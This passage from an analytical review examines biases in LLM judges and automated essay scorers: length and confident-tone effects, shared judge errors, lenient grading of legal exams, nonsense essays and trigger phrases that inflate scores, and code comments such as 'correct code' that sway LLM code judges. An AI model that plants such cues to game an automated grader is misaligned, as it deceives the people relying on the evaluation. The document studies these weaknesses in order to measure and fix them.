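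These figures rule out a judge that habitually picks the longer answer on MT-Bench, but not a length bias, because the calculation ignores which answer is better. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 per cent of pairs and worse in 60 per cent. A judge picks the longer answer 95 per cent of the time when it is better and 20 per cent of the time when it is worse. Overall, it picks the longer answer in 38 + 12 = 50 per cent of pairs, so its verdicts show no relationship with length. But its error rate is 20 per cent when the longer answer is worse, four times the 5 per cent when the longer answer is better.

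The evidence that length bias has declined over time is also weak. The correlation was 0.0031 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The decline appears only when Norman and colleagues compare their figures with those from 2023-era research, which measured the effect differently, so these data don't show when or why any decline happened.

A correlation with length also gives no information about formatting, vocabulary or tone. Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one grading prompt. Their result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, who tested a different kind of judge, reward models, and held correctness fixed.

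### Confident and hedged answers

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, varied tone while holding correctness fixed. They took 320 short factual questions and wrote four answers to each: right and confident, right and hedged, wrong and confident, and wrong and hedged. The hedged versions opened with phrases such as "I think" or "probably". They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), for a total of 5,120 answers. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, always had a reference answer.

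When GPT-4o-mini marked answers one at a time, hedging made no difference. It accepted 99.84 per cent of the confident right answers and 99.92 per cent of the hedged ones. The results changed when it had to compare two answers and say which was more correct:

| Pair (1,280 of each) | Chose confident | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
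| Hedged right, confident wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, GPT-4o-mini chose the confident one almost every time, even though the correct verdict was a tie, which it usually gave when both were wrong. Confidence made up for a wrong answer in only two of 1,280 pairs. For this judge on these questions, confident wording affected the verdict almost only when the answers were otherwise equal.

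Datta and Baitalik point out that the judge may instead have been rewarding resemblance to the reference answer, since a direct answer is closer to it than one beginning "I think". The questions were also very easy to mark, because the judge only had to check whether an answer gave the same name or fact as the reference. The experiment doesn't show how confidence affects a judge that has no reference and doesn't know the answer.

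In an earlier pilot with 80 answers, GPT-4o-mini accepted 95 per cent of the confident right answers but only 60 per cent of the hedged ones, which seemed to show a much larger bias. Datta and Baitalik checked the mistakes and found that some of the hedged Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. The gap disappeared when they rewrote the templates, so the apparent bias had come mostly from their own wording.

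### Why judges agree with one another

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) claim more broadly in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that LLM judges often agree because they reward the same surface features. The researchers had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, making 105,600 evaluations in total. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had an average correlation of only 0.72.

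One task was to write an investor pitch for an education start-up in China after 2021. The answer projected rapid growth in after-school tutoring, although China had banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren that year. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and professional tone.

Song and colleagues then tried a different judging method, called MERG. The judge first writes notes on the subject, including professional standards and common pitfalls. It then lists biases that might affect its score, such as favoring a confident tone. It uses these notes to write a rubric for the task, then scores the text on each part of the rubric, citing evidence from the text. With MERG, Claude identified the ban and lowered its score for the pitch to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

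Across the tasks, MERG lowered the average correlation between the judges' scores from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers by DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers by Qwen3-235B. In a further test, when each judge wrote its own rubric with no shared structure, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.25. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", raised them to 0.54 and 0.70. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from shared surface cues and a shared rubric.

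The data support the point about rubrics better than the point about surface cues. Two good teachers will agree less if each invents a marking scheme, because they will be measuring different things. Agreement would therefore be expected to fall under MERG even if the original scores had followed content closely. Song and colleagues reply that noise alone would have lowered agreement everywhere, whereas it rose for educational and academic writing and fell for literature. But judges are likely to write similar rubrics in fields with settled standards, which would produce the same pattern whatever they had rewarded before.

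Other results in the paper also have ordinary explanations. Averaging over 100 tasks cancels out much of the random variation in individual scores, so agreement about models should be higher than agreement about single answers. Song and colleagues found that the judges agreed less about the answers of better models, and suggested that high quality pushes judges towards surface cues. But strong models also write fewer terrible answers, and correlations shrink when the things being compared are more alike. The weakest of the 32 models was also among those on which the judges agreed least, which doesn't fit the pattern.

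The main limitation is that Song and colleagues never changed how an answer was presented while keeping its content the same. Nobody scored the tutoring pitch in plain prose, so we don't know whether its formatting earned it any points. They also had no human scores and say they can't tell which procedure is more accurate. Still, two strong judges missed a fatal error in the pitch until the procedure led them to recall the relevant law, and a third missed it even then.

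The evidence that judges share mistakes is firmer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a specialised judging model on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent if their errors had been independent. The middle score of the three did not beat the single most accurate judge on any dataset, though picking that judge with hindsight gives it an advantage. Agreement among the three judges is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones would be. The overlap could come from a shared preference for polished answers, but shared training data, ambiguous questions or wrong labels could explain it equally well.

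Cao and colleagues found that when two LLM judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of comparisons of single attributes. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better, though all of them found the same plan more specific. Agreement was much lower on whether the final answer was correct (66.0 per cent) and on factual accuracy (64.2 per cent), where chance would give 50 per cent.

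This may mean that judges agree more about style than about correctness, but some of the difference comes from how the pairs were chosen. If correctness strongly influences the verdict, judges who disagree about the winner will often disagree about correctness too. The influence of correctness also varies between models. Cao and colleagues estimated from the judges' choices that Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness, so it could detect a mistake and still prefer the answer that contains it.

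### Creative writing with the errors removed

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of texts in which neither contained obvious mistakes. The 1,800 pairs, in English and Chinese, included stories, poems, speeches and advertisements. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, and trained annotators rated the rest for creative quality. Four reward models that return only a score, including the Skywork model that led RM-Bench, agreed with the annotators on 52.7 per cent of pairs, and 14 LLM judges agreed with them on 53.9 per cent.

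Ying and colleagues infer that reward models mostly learn to detect objective errors. That is hard to reconcile with RM-Bench, where the Skywork model preferred the wrong answer in about 70 per cent of the hard pairs in mathematics and code. A more modest reading is that these models are poor at judging creative quality. Ying and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the models would choose polish over correctness, because it didn't test correctness.

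The figures are also imprecise. The paper gives two of the four reward models identical English scores in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. Correcting it would probably move the average by no more than about four points. The lengths were not closely matched either, since the English texts that annotators preferred varied about three times as much in length as the ones they rejected. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7 per cent with 81.8 per cent for a reward model that writes out its reasoning first, but 81.8 per cent is the best English score of any model they tested. The three reasoning models averaged about 65 per cent over both languages.

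### Legal answers marked by experts

Legal exams let researchers compare an LLM judge with qualified examiners on long answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a set case, and the official committee marked it. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

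Each cell below gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

| Writer of the judgment | Use of legal provisions (out of 30) | Style and language (out of 10) | Total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three candidates that the committee failed. The committee found serious legal errors in all three judgments, including citations of provisions that don't exist. It said that GPT-4.1's text looked like a professional ruling until read carefully, and its members admitted that the judgments had at first seemed legally sound to them too.

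The marks for Bielik, a small Polish model, make it less likely that good writing misled GPT-4o. The committee found Bielik's judgment so terse that it was hard to follow, and complained that it didn't use legal terminology. GPT-4o still gave it 8 out of 10 for style and language, and a total only five points below the best. A judge with a strong fluency bias should have marked it lower. GPT-4o behaved more like the judge in the coat example that gave every answer a 7. It barely distinguished the three judgments, and it scored Claude's above GPT-4.1's. This evidence covers only one judge, from 2024, and three answers.

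*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement on essays for the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 essays, each with the question, the official marking rules and a model answer. All 29 gave similar scores on ten of the essays.

The other five essays answered one question about company directors. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the case, and the marking rules don't cover this. Two examiners gave these answers between 6 and 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 scored them in or near the range of the more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. The judges' leniency isn't a mistake, since two qualified examiners took the same view. But an employer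 who needs missing citations to be penalized heavily would have to say so in the rubric, because adding more LLM judges wouldn't add the stricter view.

The judges in the Polish, Thai and hedging experiments all had a reference answer, but their results ranged from useless to almost perfect, so a reference isn't enough by itself. A judge can grade a single name by checking whether it matches the reference. Grading a legal judgment is harder because the judge has to work out whether different arguments and citations amount to the same analysis, which requires much of the expertise that the reference was supposed to replace. The Thai rules may have made this easier by having judges assess the correctness of the conclusion separately from the quality of the reasoning. But the Thai judges also included much newer models than GPT-4o, so comparing the two exams doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

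To measure directly what extra material adds, researchers must have the same judge mark the same items with and without it. Kumar and colleagues did this with source texts and found a clear gain. The gain from a reference answer could be quite different, because it gives the judge the conclusion as well as evidence.

### Stronger models and the two failures

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of fluency bias for length and formatting, and Datta and Baitalik for confident tone, because they changed the style of answers without changing whether they were right. Insensitivity to errors better explains the Polish marks and the tutoring pitch. It also explains why the Skywork model chose the wrong answer in a quarter of the RM-Bench pairs with matching styles. It probably explains the JudgeBench mistakes too, although style may have contributed to some.

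Stronger models are much better at detecting errors. Agreement with the JudgeBench labels was 66.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 75.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 81.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the best judges of early 2026 exceeded 95 per cent. Whether stronger models also have less fluency bias is less clear. On RM-Bench, accuracy was 25 points lower on hard cases than on easy ones for Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, and 42 points lower for the Skywork model, with 8 billion. But SOLAR, with 10.7 billion, was more accurate on the hard cases, so training seems to matter at least as much as size. The length correlations don't help answer the question, because they were close to zero for old and new models alike.

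A fluency bias should do less harm in a judge that detects errors better, even if the bias stays the same, because the judge will find fewer pairs equally correct. Confident wording decided GPT-4o-mini's verdicts almost only when two answers were equally right or equally wrong, which did little damage on easy questions with a reference answer. On JudgeBench, the same model chose the right answer in only about two thirds of pairs, and its verdict often depended on which answer came first. If confident wording also decides between answers that the model can't tell apart, many of those verdicts could go to the more confident answer. Testing the model on hedged and confident versions of the JudgeBench answers would be a good way to find out.

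## Automated essay scoring

In 1966, Ellis Page showed that a computer could imitate human essay markers. His program measured 32 features of 276 essays by high-school students, and its scores correlated at 0.65 with the average human mark (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020, *Automated Evaluation of Writing*). Page called the qualities that matter in writing "trins", for intrinsic, and the things a computer could count in their place "proxes", for approximations. For example, the program counted the words that weren't on a list of common words, because it couldn't tell whether a student had chosen the right word.

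A proxy works as long as it correlates with the quality it replaces. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) compares using a proxy to judging how well read people are by the books in their house. The guess is usually right, but people can buy books without reading them.

### How a scorer learns to mark

The second version of e-rater, the ETS engine, worked in much the same way. It estimated the sophistication of a student's vocabulary from the rarity and length of the words. It estimated organisation and development from the number and average length of "discourse elements", which Perelman equates with paragraphs.

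To turn such measurements into a score, developers start with essays that people have marked holistically, with one mark for overall quality. They then fit a formula such as

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n$$

where each $x$ is a feature, such as average word length, and each $b$ is its weight. The fitting procedure finds the weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the human marks, so the formula picks up the raters' habits too. If longer essays tended to get higher marks, length gets a positive weight, even if no rater cared about it.

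A holistic mark also combines several qualities. In a 1961 study that Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe, 53 readers from fields including law, science and business sorted student essays by merit, without being told what merit meant. The readers fell into five groups. One gave priority to ideas, and the others to form, style, mechanics or wording. A scorer trained only on holistic marks has no separate rating of the ideas to learn from.

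Neural scorers learn their own features from the text of an essay, but they still train on human marks. *Review of feedback in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jong, Kim and Ri, 2023) dates them to 2016. In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Ormerod (2025) trained one on 15,594 argumentative essays by school pupils and tested it on another 10,402. Its agreement with the human marks was 0.86 on a weighted kappa, compared with 0.745 between human raters. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

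An essay-scoring model can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with one another, because each rater has quirks and training on thousands of marks averages many of them out. That doesn't make the model a better judge of ideas, because good ideas and good prose often occur together in ordinary essays, and a model that responds mainly to the prose can still agree closely with the raters.

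LLM graders need no such fitting, because developers can put the rubric in the prompt.

### Essays written to fool e-rater

ETS researchers looked for e-rater's weaknesses by inviting writing specialists, linguists, software experts and others to write essays that the program would mark too high or too low (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, *Stumping E-Rater*, 2001). Human readers marked the same essays and were within one point of each other 92 per cent of the time. e-rater was within one point of the readers only 65 per cent of the time, according to the summary in NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a position statement by an American association of English teachers. In ordinary use, e-rater had agreed with human readers about as often as they agreed with each other, on average about 92 per cent of the time in both cases, according to Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring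 for Nonnative English Speakers*.

The program marked essays too high more often than too low. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the most successful entry repeated one paragraph 37 times. Other writers got high marks by reusing key phrases from the question and agreeing with it instead of analysing it. Essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions got lower marks than they deserved. The writers were trying to cause errors, so the 65 per cent does not estimate e-rater's accuracy in a real exam. Powers and colleagues warned against using such a program as the only marker in high-stakes tests.

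In 2014 Perelman and three students built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a nonsense essay. One of its essays contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. All of them got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6.

Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays were between 950 and 999 words long. This fits Perelman's view that e-rater rewards length, but he doesn't give the lengths of the other 22 essays, so we can't tell how much length affected the scores. The effect of rare words is also uncertain. An ETS study found only a modest gain from replacing short, common words with longer and rarer ones, but Perelman objects that it replaced just 5 per cent of the words in each essay.

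BABEL shows that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text. It is less informative about false essays, since nonsense makes no claims that anyone could check. Robertson, in *Erater robotic essay grader effectiveness*, describes a more relevant case, in which a plainly false essay about the cost of college got a 6. This is only one essay, so it doesn't show how often false essays score well.

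### Overstable and oversensitive scorers

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. They took 2,600 school essays on eight questions and altered up to a quarter of each. Some alterations added false statements, irrelevant true statements, song lyrics or repeated sentences, and others deleted sentences, shuffled them or damaged the grammar. The researchers then scored both versions with EASE, an open-source system that uses measured features, and with four neural systems.

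EASE gave higher marks to about 80 per cent of the altered essays, which Kabra and colleagues had expected to get lower marks. For essays altered with false statements, EASE and the neural scorer Memory-Nets raised the mark about half the time. Another neural scorer, LSTM-MoT, lowered the mark for 91 per cent of the essays with added text. It also lowered marks for essays with deleted sentences, so it may have been responding to the disruption rather than the falsehoods.

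The five scorers also marked BABEL essays, and their scores varied widely. A scorer built on the language model BERT gave the essays between 87 and 97 per cent of the available range, depending on the question. Its developers had trained it to recognise off-topic essays and shuffled paragraphs, but this evidently didn't enable it to detect nonsense. SkipFlow, which is designed to capture coherence, gave them between 20 and 40 per cent. Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the scorers gave BABEL essays at least 60 per cent, but in their own figures only two of the five did so on every question.

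Scorers are overstable if heavy damage to an essay barely changes its score, and Singla found that such scorers can also be oversensitive to tiny changes. A scorer can have both faults if a few words determine its score, because deleting the other words then makes little difference, while adding a few influential ones makes a large difference.

To find out which words mattered, Singla used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words. The calculation starts with an empty input, moves gradually towards the full essay and adds up each word's effect on the score along the way:

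$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b + \alpha(x - b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the scorer, $x$ is the essay in numerical form, $b$ is the empty input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the empty input to 1 at the full essay. If the empty input scores zero, the words' shares add up to the essay's score.

Singla applied this to three neural scorers, using 100 essays for each of the eight questions, and deleted the words with the smallest shares. A BERT-based scorer kept 95 per cent of its original agreement with human marks after losing a quarter of the words, and the other two could lose even more. Shuffling the sentences changed SkipFlow's scores by 10 per cent and the others' by 2 or 3 per cent. Parekh and colleagues found that SkipFlow needed, on average, only about 31 per cent of an essay's words to come within one point of the score it gave the full essay.

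Singla also tested for the opposite fault, by searching for short strings of words that would change the score of almost any essay. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's mark for every answer to one question, by an average of half the scale. The question was about the mood of a memoir, and "grateful" was a sensible answer, so SkipFlow had probably learned that such words appear in good answers. Other three-word strings were less reliable. Across the scorers and questions that Singla reports in detail, three-word strings raised the marks of 41 to 100 per cent of essays. Finding these strings requires access to the model, but any student could use one that somebody else had found.

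The evidence that these scorers reward false statements is weaker than the title of Parekh and colleagues' paper suggests. In their example, adding false statements to the start of an essay raised SkipFlow's mark from 24 to 25 out of 30 and left the other scorer's mark at 18. This looks more like insensitivity to errors than a tendency to reward them.

### Second readers and warning flags

Testing organisations reply that a machine doesn't have to catch everything if people also mark the essays. According to the ETS rules that Perelman quotes, a trained rater marks each GRE essay before e-rater does. If the two marks closely agree, the candidate gets their average. If not, a second person marks the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks.

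This rule should stop BABEL essays from getting high scores, because a 1 from the rater and a 6 from e-rater would trigger the second reading. It offers less protection against small errors. If a one-point difference counts as close agreement, an essay that gets a 4 from the rater and a 5 from e-rater ends up with 4.5. The rule also can't catch a false claim that the rater misses or is supposed to ignore. Some tests have no such safeguard. Pearson's scorer marks essays for the Pearson Test of English on its own, and Singla reports that schools in Ohio have used automatic scoring without human involvement.

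Developers also add flags for suspicious essays. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later summary of the 2001 study, reports that newer versions of the program detect that kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters. Other ETS flags pick out essays that are off topic, copy the question or have an unusual structure.

ETS researchers later built software to flag essays generated by BABEL. Perelman considers it unnecessary because no student could run BABEL in an exam. He is more worried about students who memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, whose essays the software would probably miss. He also points out that the new version of e-rater still gave BABEL essays respectable scores. On what was probably a teacher-certification task, about three quarters of 20,000 such essays got a 5.

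Singla tried a more general detector, which uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how surprising a text is. On one question it flagged every BABEL essay and every shuffled essay, but only about 1 per cent of normal ones. It would have no basis for flagging a fluent essay that makes a false claim, because the language of such an essay isn't surprising.

### When the rubric allows false claims

The testing organisations also make the more basic point that their rubrics measure writing, not factual truth. To get a top mark on the GRE's opinion essay, a candidate typically has to take a clear and insightful position, support it with compelling reasons or persuasive examples, organise the analysis well and write fluent, correct English. None of these criteria requires the examples to be true. NCTE complains that raters are told not to judge the accuracy of information, and that machines match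 people partly because people have learned to mark like machines. But there is a reasonable case for telling raters to ignore accuracy, since candidates in a timed exam can't look anything up.

One way to decide whether a high mark is the scorer's fault is to give the essay to trained raters with the same rubric. A BABEL essay takes no position and offers no reasons, so a 6 is the scorer's fault, as it is for an essay that repeats one paragraph 37 times. If an essay misdates a battle but argues well, careful raters might also give it a 6, and the mark then follows from the rubric. The false essay about college costs is harder to classify, because an absurd example is unlikely to persuade even a rater who has been told not to check facts.

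Kabra and colleagues' survey of 200 people suggests that human markers may not penalise falsehood much either. The participants marked essays altered in several ways, four of which are in the table.

| Alteration | People who lowered the mark | Average fall in the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged grammar | 91.3% | 39.5% |
| Irrelevant true statements | 88.6% | 29.2% |
| False statements | 79.9% | 23.9% |
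| Shuffled sentences | 68.6% | 24.2% |

False statements lowered an essay's score less than irrelevant true ones did, and much less than bad grammar. People who penalised the false statements mainly cited relevance and organisation, not accuracy. This may be partly because some participants believed the statements, which came from a web page of fake facts that people are likely to remember as true. The true and false statements also covered different subjects, so the comparison between them is not clean. Still, the results give little reason to think that a scorer fitted to ordinary human marks would learn to penalise false claims.

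The rubric can't justify rewarding fluency when the test is meant to measure knowledge. A biology answer that reverses cause and effect should lose marks however well it reads. For such tests, developers have built separate content scorers that tolerate some spelling and grammar mistakes if the answer contains the required information. But Beigman Klebanov and Madnani explain that most of these scorers compare an answer with others that people have marked as correct, without explicit fact-checking or reasoning. A wrong answer that closely resembles a right one could therefore still be marked correct.

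### Second-language writers

On the GRE opinion essay, e-rater scored candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. This complicates NCTE's warning that second-language writers will be marked too harshly, as might be expected from a scorer that relies on the quality of the language.

ETS researchers suggested that some candidates had memorised long passages in coaching schools. A human rater might recognise such a passage as somewhat off topic, but e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. Perelman suggests another cause. Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, detects only about 40 per cent of errors with articles ("a" and "the") and 25 per cent of errors with prepositions. If native speakers of Mandarin make many of these errors, e-rater will miss much of what human raters penalise. Both explanations could be true, and the difference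 in marks is consistent with either.

E-rater is better at spotting non-standard verb forms. Perelman connects this with the finding that e-rater gave African American candidates lower marks than human raters did. So whether a scorer favors or penalizes a group may depend on which features of that group's English it can detect.

Ormerod reports an apparently large bias in the opposite direction from the Chinese GRE result. For pupils still learning English, the standardised difference between the neural scorer's marks and the human marks was −0.59. By the paper's formula, the model marked these pupils more than half a standard deviation too low. On a six-point scale, that would mean lowering roughly half of their essays by a point, yet the model matched the human mark exactly on 67 per cent of essays overall. These figures could both be right, but the table may instead show how far each group's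 marks fell below the general average, which would be a gap in attainment rather than a bias in the scorer. Someone should recheck the calculation before using the result as evidence either way.

Agreement with human raters is also an incomplete test of fairness. If the raters mark down a pupil's ideas because of poor grammar, a scorer that matches them perfectly will do the same.

### What this means for LLM graders

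The experiments by Kabra and colleagues and by Singla tested scorers that are much less capable than current LLMs, so they can't show whether LLM graders have the same weaknesses. An LLM that can follow an argument should easily recognise BABEL's output as nonsense, and it will usually know that the Earth isn't flat, but this doesn't guarantee that it will mark accurately. In the Polish legal exam, GPT-4o, an older model, gave high marks to judgments with invented citations, which suggests that graders can fail to penalise errors even without the crude word-counting that caused this problem in earlier scorers.

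It is still unclear from this evidence whether LLM graders also favour fluent English over accurate content. Testers could find out by writing the usual four versions of each essay, with second-language English as the plain style. The second-language versions should contain real learners' errors, including the article and preposition errors that e-rater tended to miss. Graders should mark all four versions under a rubric for writing quality and again under one for factual accuracy. Polished English may deserve a higher mark for writing quality. If it also raises the mark for accuracy, the grader is penalising second-language writers for their English, which that rubric excludes.

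## Judges of computer code

Checking whether an essay is true can take hours of research, but a tester can run a program and look at the output. Nobody can try every possible input, so tests can miss errors, but a single wrong output proves that the program is wrong, however good the code looks.

Testers can also easily change how code reads without changing whether it is correct. The surface of a program includes its layout, variable names, comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores) and how sophisticated it looks. If a tester replaces the name "total_sum" with "zhVMfD" throughout, the program still computes the same result. Testers can check this by running both versions, whereas when they rewrite prose they have to ask readers whether the meaning survived.

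An LLM judge that only reads a program has to work out what the code would do when run. If it can't, it may judge the code by how it looks.

### Six changes that leave the output alone

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested eight LLM judges, most of them from 2024, on programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took 200 problems from a programming contest for beginners, each with one solution the contest had accepted and one it had rejected for giving a wrong answer. They removed the original comments, then altered every solution in six ways. The judge received the problem and the program, with no tests or reference solution, and had to explain its reasoning before calling the program correct or incorrect.

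GPT-4o accepted 89.5 per cent of the correct solutions among the unaltered C++ programs, but it also accepted 41.6 per cent of the incorrect ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter. Across the five languages, it accepted 21 per cent of the incorrect programs but rejected a third of the correct ones.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of programs that each judge marked correct, averaged over the five languages.

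| Alteration | GPT-4o, right code | GPT-4o, wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment: "correct code" | +6.3 | +11.0 | +16.2 | +16.8 |
| Comment: an expert wrote this | +1.3 | +2.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Comment: a beginner wrote this | −5.2 | −6.3 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Comments that misdescribe the program | −24.5 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.8 |
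| Variable names of 24 random letters | −0.3 | +4.5 | +5.3 | +10.0 |
| One unused function | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +2.1 |

If a judge responded only to what the programs do, its verdicts would not shift at all. Larger models were not reliably less affected. Misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's verdicts more than GPT-4o-mini's, and Llama 3.1 70B's more than Llama 3.1 8B's.

### Claims in the comments

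Four of the six alterations add claims rather than change the style. "Correct code" is a claim about exactly what the judge has to decide. The expert comments are not only about the author, since one also includes the claim that the code "guarantees a correct solution". Several of the beginner comments are warnings, such as that the code "can't be trusted to be correct". The judges had no reason to trust any of these notes, which appeared on both correct and incorrect programs.

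The expert's guarantee moved GPT-4o by only 1 or 2 points, while the words "correct code" moved it by 6 and 11. If the judge were deferring to expertise, the guarantee should have had the larger effect. Perhaps the phrase looks like a label left by somebody who had already marked the program, or perhaps it has more effect because the prompt asked for a verdict in the same words. Testers could find out by trying other phrases with the same meaning.

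CodeLlama-34B, a model trained for programming, did worst with this comment. The comment raised the share of wrong Python programs that the model passed from 79 to 98 per cent. With the comment, the model also passed all of the right programs.

The misleading comments are harder to classify. A language model wrote two or three false descriptions of each program. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. A false comment is a real fault that a human reviewer would want fixed, but the prompt's only question was whether the program did its task, so rejecting a working program for this reason was a mistake.

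### Why unreadable names helped wrong programs

The two remaining alterations are stylistic. One replaced variable names with random 24-letter names, and it moved the verdicts towards "correct" in 80 per cent of the comparisons across judges and languages. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges rewarded whatever is easy to read. Moon and colleagues also tested names of different lengths on Gemini 2.0 Flash with the Python programs. One-letter names made it stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length.

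Their explanation is that long names may look abstract or sophisticated to the judge. If so, the judge is still responding to appearance, but to apparent abstraction or sophistication rather than readability. A tester who assumed that "fluent" code means clean, simple code would then look for the bias in the wrong direction.

I'd put at least as much weight on another explanation, which is that long random names hide the bug.

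To find a mistake, a judge has to keep track of what each variable holds, which is harder when the names are long, meaningless strings. A judge that loses track may miss the mistake and pass the program, in which case the change of style would have made it less sensitive to errors.

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. Its measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(R) - z(W)$$

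where $R$ is the share of right programs that the judge passes, $W$ is the share of wrong programs that it passes, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. If an alteration only makes the judge more lenient, both shares rise and $d'$ stays about the same. If it hides errors, $d'$ falls.

Applied to the five-language averages, the formula gives these values:

| Judge | Unaltered | "Correct code" | Random names |
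|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.07 |

The "correct code" comment made both judges more lenient without making them worse at telling right programs from wrong ones. The random names did make them worse, and also lowered sensitivity in the other four general-purpose models, though hardly at all in the smallest. The drops are modest, and the sensitivity formula assumes that the judge's impressions of right and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width. But the judges' written reasoning fits this pattern. In the published examples, a judge that read "correct code" reasoned soundly but gave a verdict that didn't follow, whereas with random names the reasoning itself was wrong.

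Hidden bugs can't fully explain the result. Claude also passed 5 points more of the correct programs, but we might expect a judge that can't follow a program to reject some correct ones by mistake. One-letter names also carry no meaning, yet they made Gemini stricter. Both explanations are probably partly right.

The unused functions are more like the padding in a long chat answer. Adding one had no consistent effect. Moon and colleagues also added eight to each Python program, making the programs more than five times as long. Gemini then passed 89 per cent of the correct programs, up from 80, and 53 per cent of the incorrect ones, up from 37. The functions came from correct solutions to other problems, so most of what the judge read was correct code unrelated to the task. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

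Having Gemini write test cases and reason through them made its verdicts somewhat steadier, but its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent. Gemini never ran the tests; doing so would be a different remedy.

### Judging an explanation of a bug

Running a program shows whether it works, but not whether a comment about it is right. Jain and colleagues gave 14 judges students' faulty programs, along with the test results and corrected versions. Most of the judges still accepted at least three quarters of the invalid comments.

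Some of the mistakes should have been easy to find, since about a fifth of the invalid comments referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, and the judges unanimously rejected only 2 per cent. A majority vote didn't help, since it rejected just 19.2 per cent.

Such leniency can also hide a difference between two systems. Human experts found 95.4 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's comments valid, against 86.5 per cent of GPT-4's. A judge that passes 96 per cent of valid comments and 75 per cent of invalid ones would pass 95.0 per cent of Opus's comments and 93.2 per cent of GPT-4's. The two systems would look nearly equal, although GPT-4's comments were invalid about three times as often.

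Jain and colleagues didn't vary the style of the comments, so their result can't be attributed to fluency bias. The judges passed nearly all of the comments. Language models wrote every comment, and the invalid ones probably read as well as the valid ones. If so, the judges couldn't have used style to tell them apart.

### Tests that reject good work

A contest problem specifies the output exactly, so any program that prints the right answers passes. Real software is often specified less precisely. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding models, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. Its change must pass hidden tests that check whether the bug is fixed and everything else still works.

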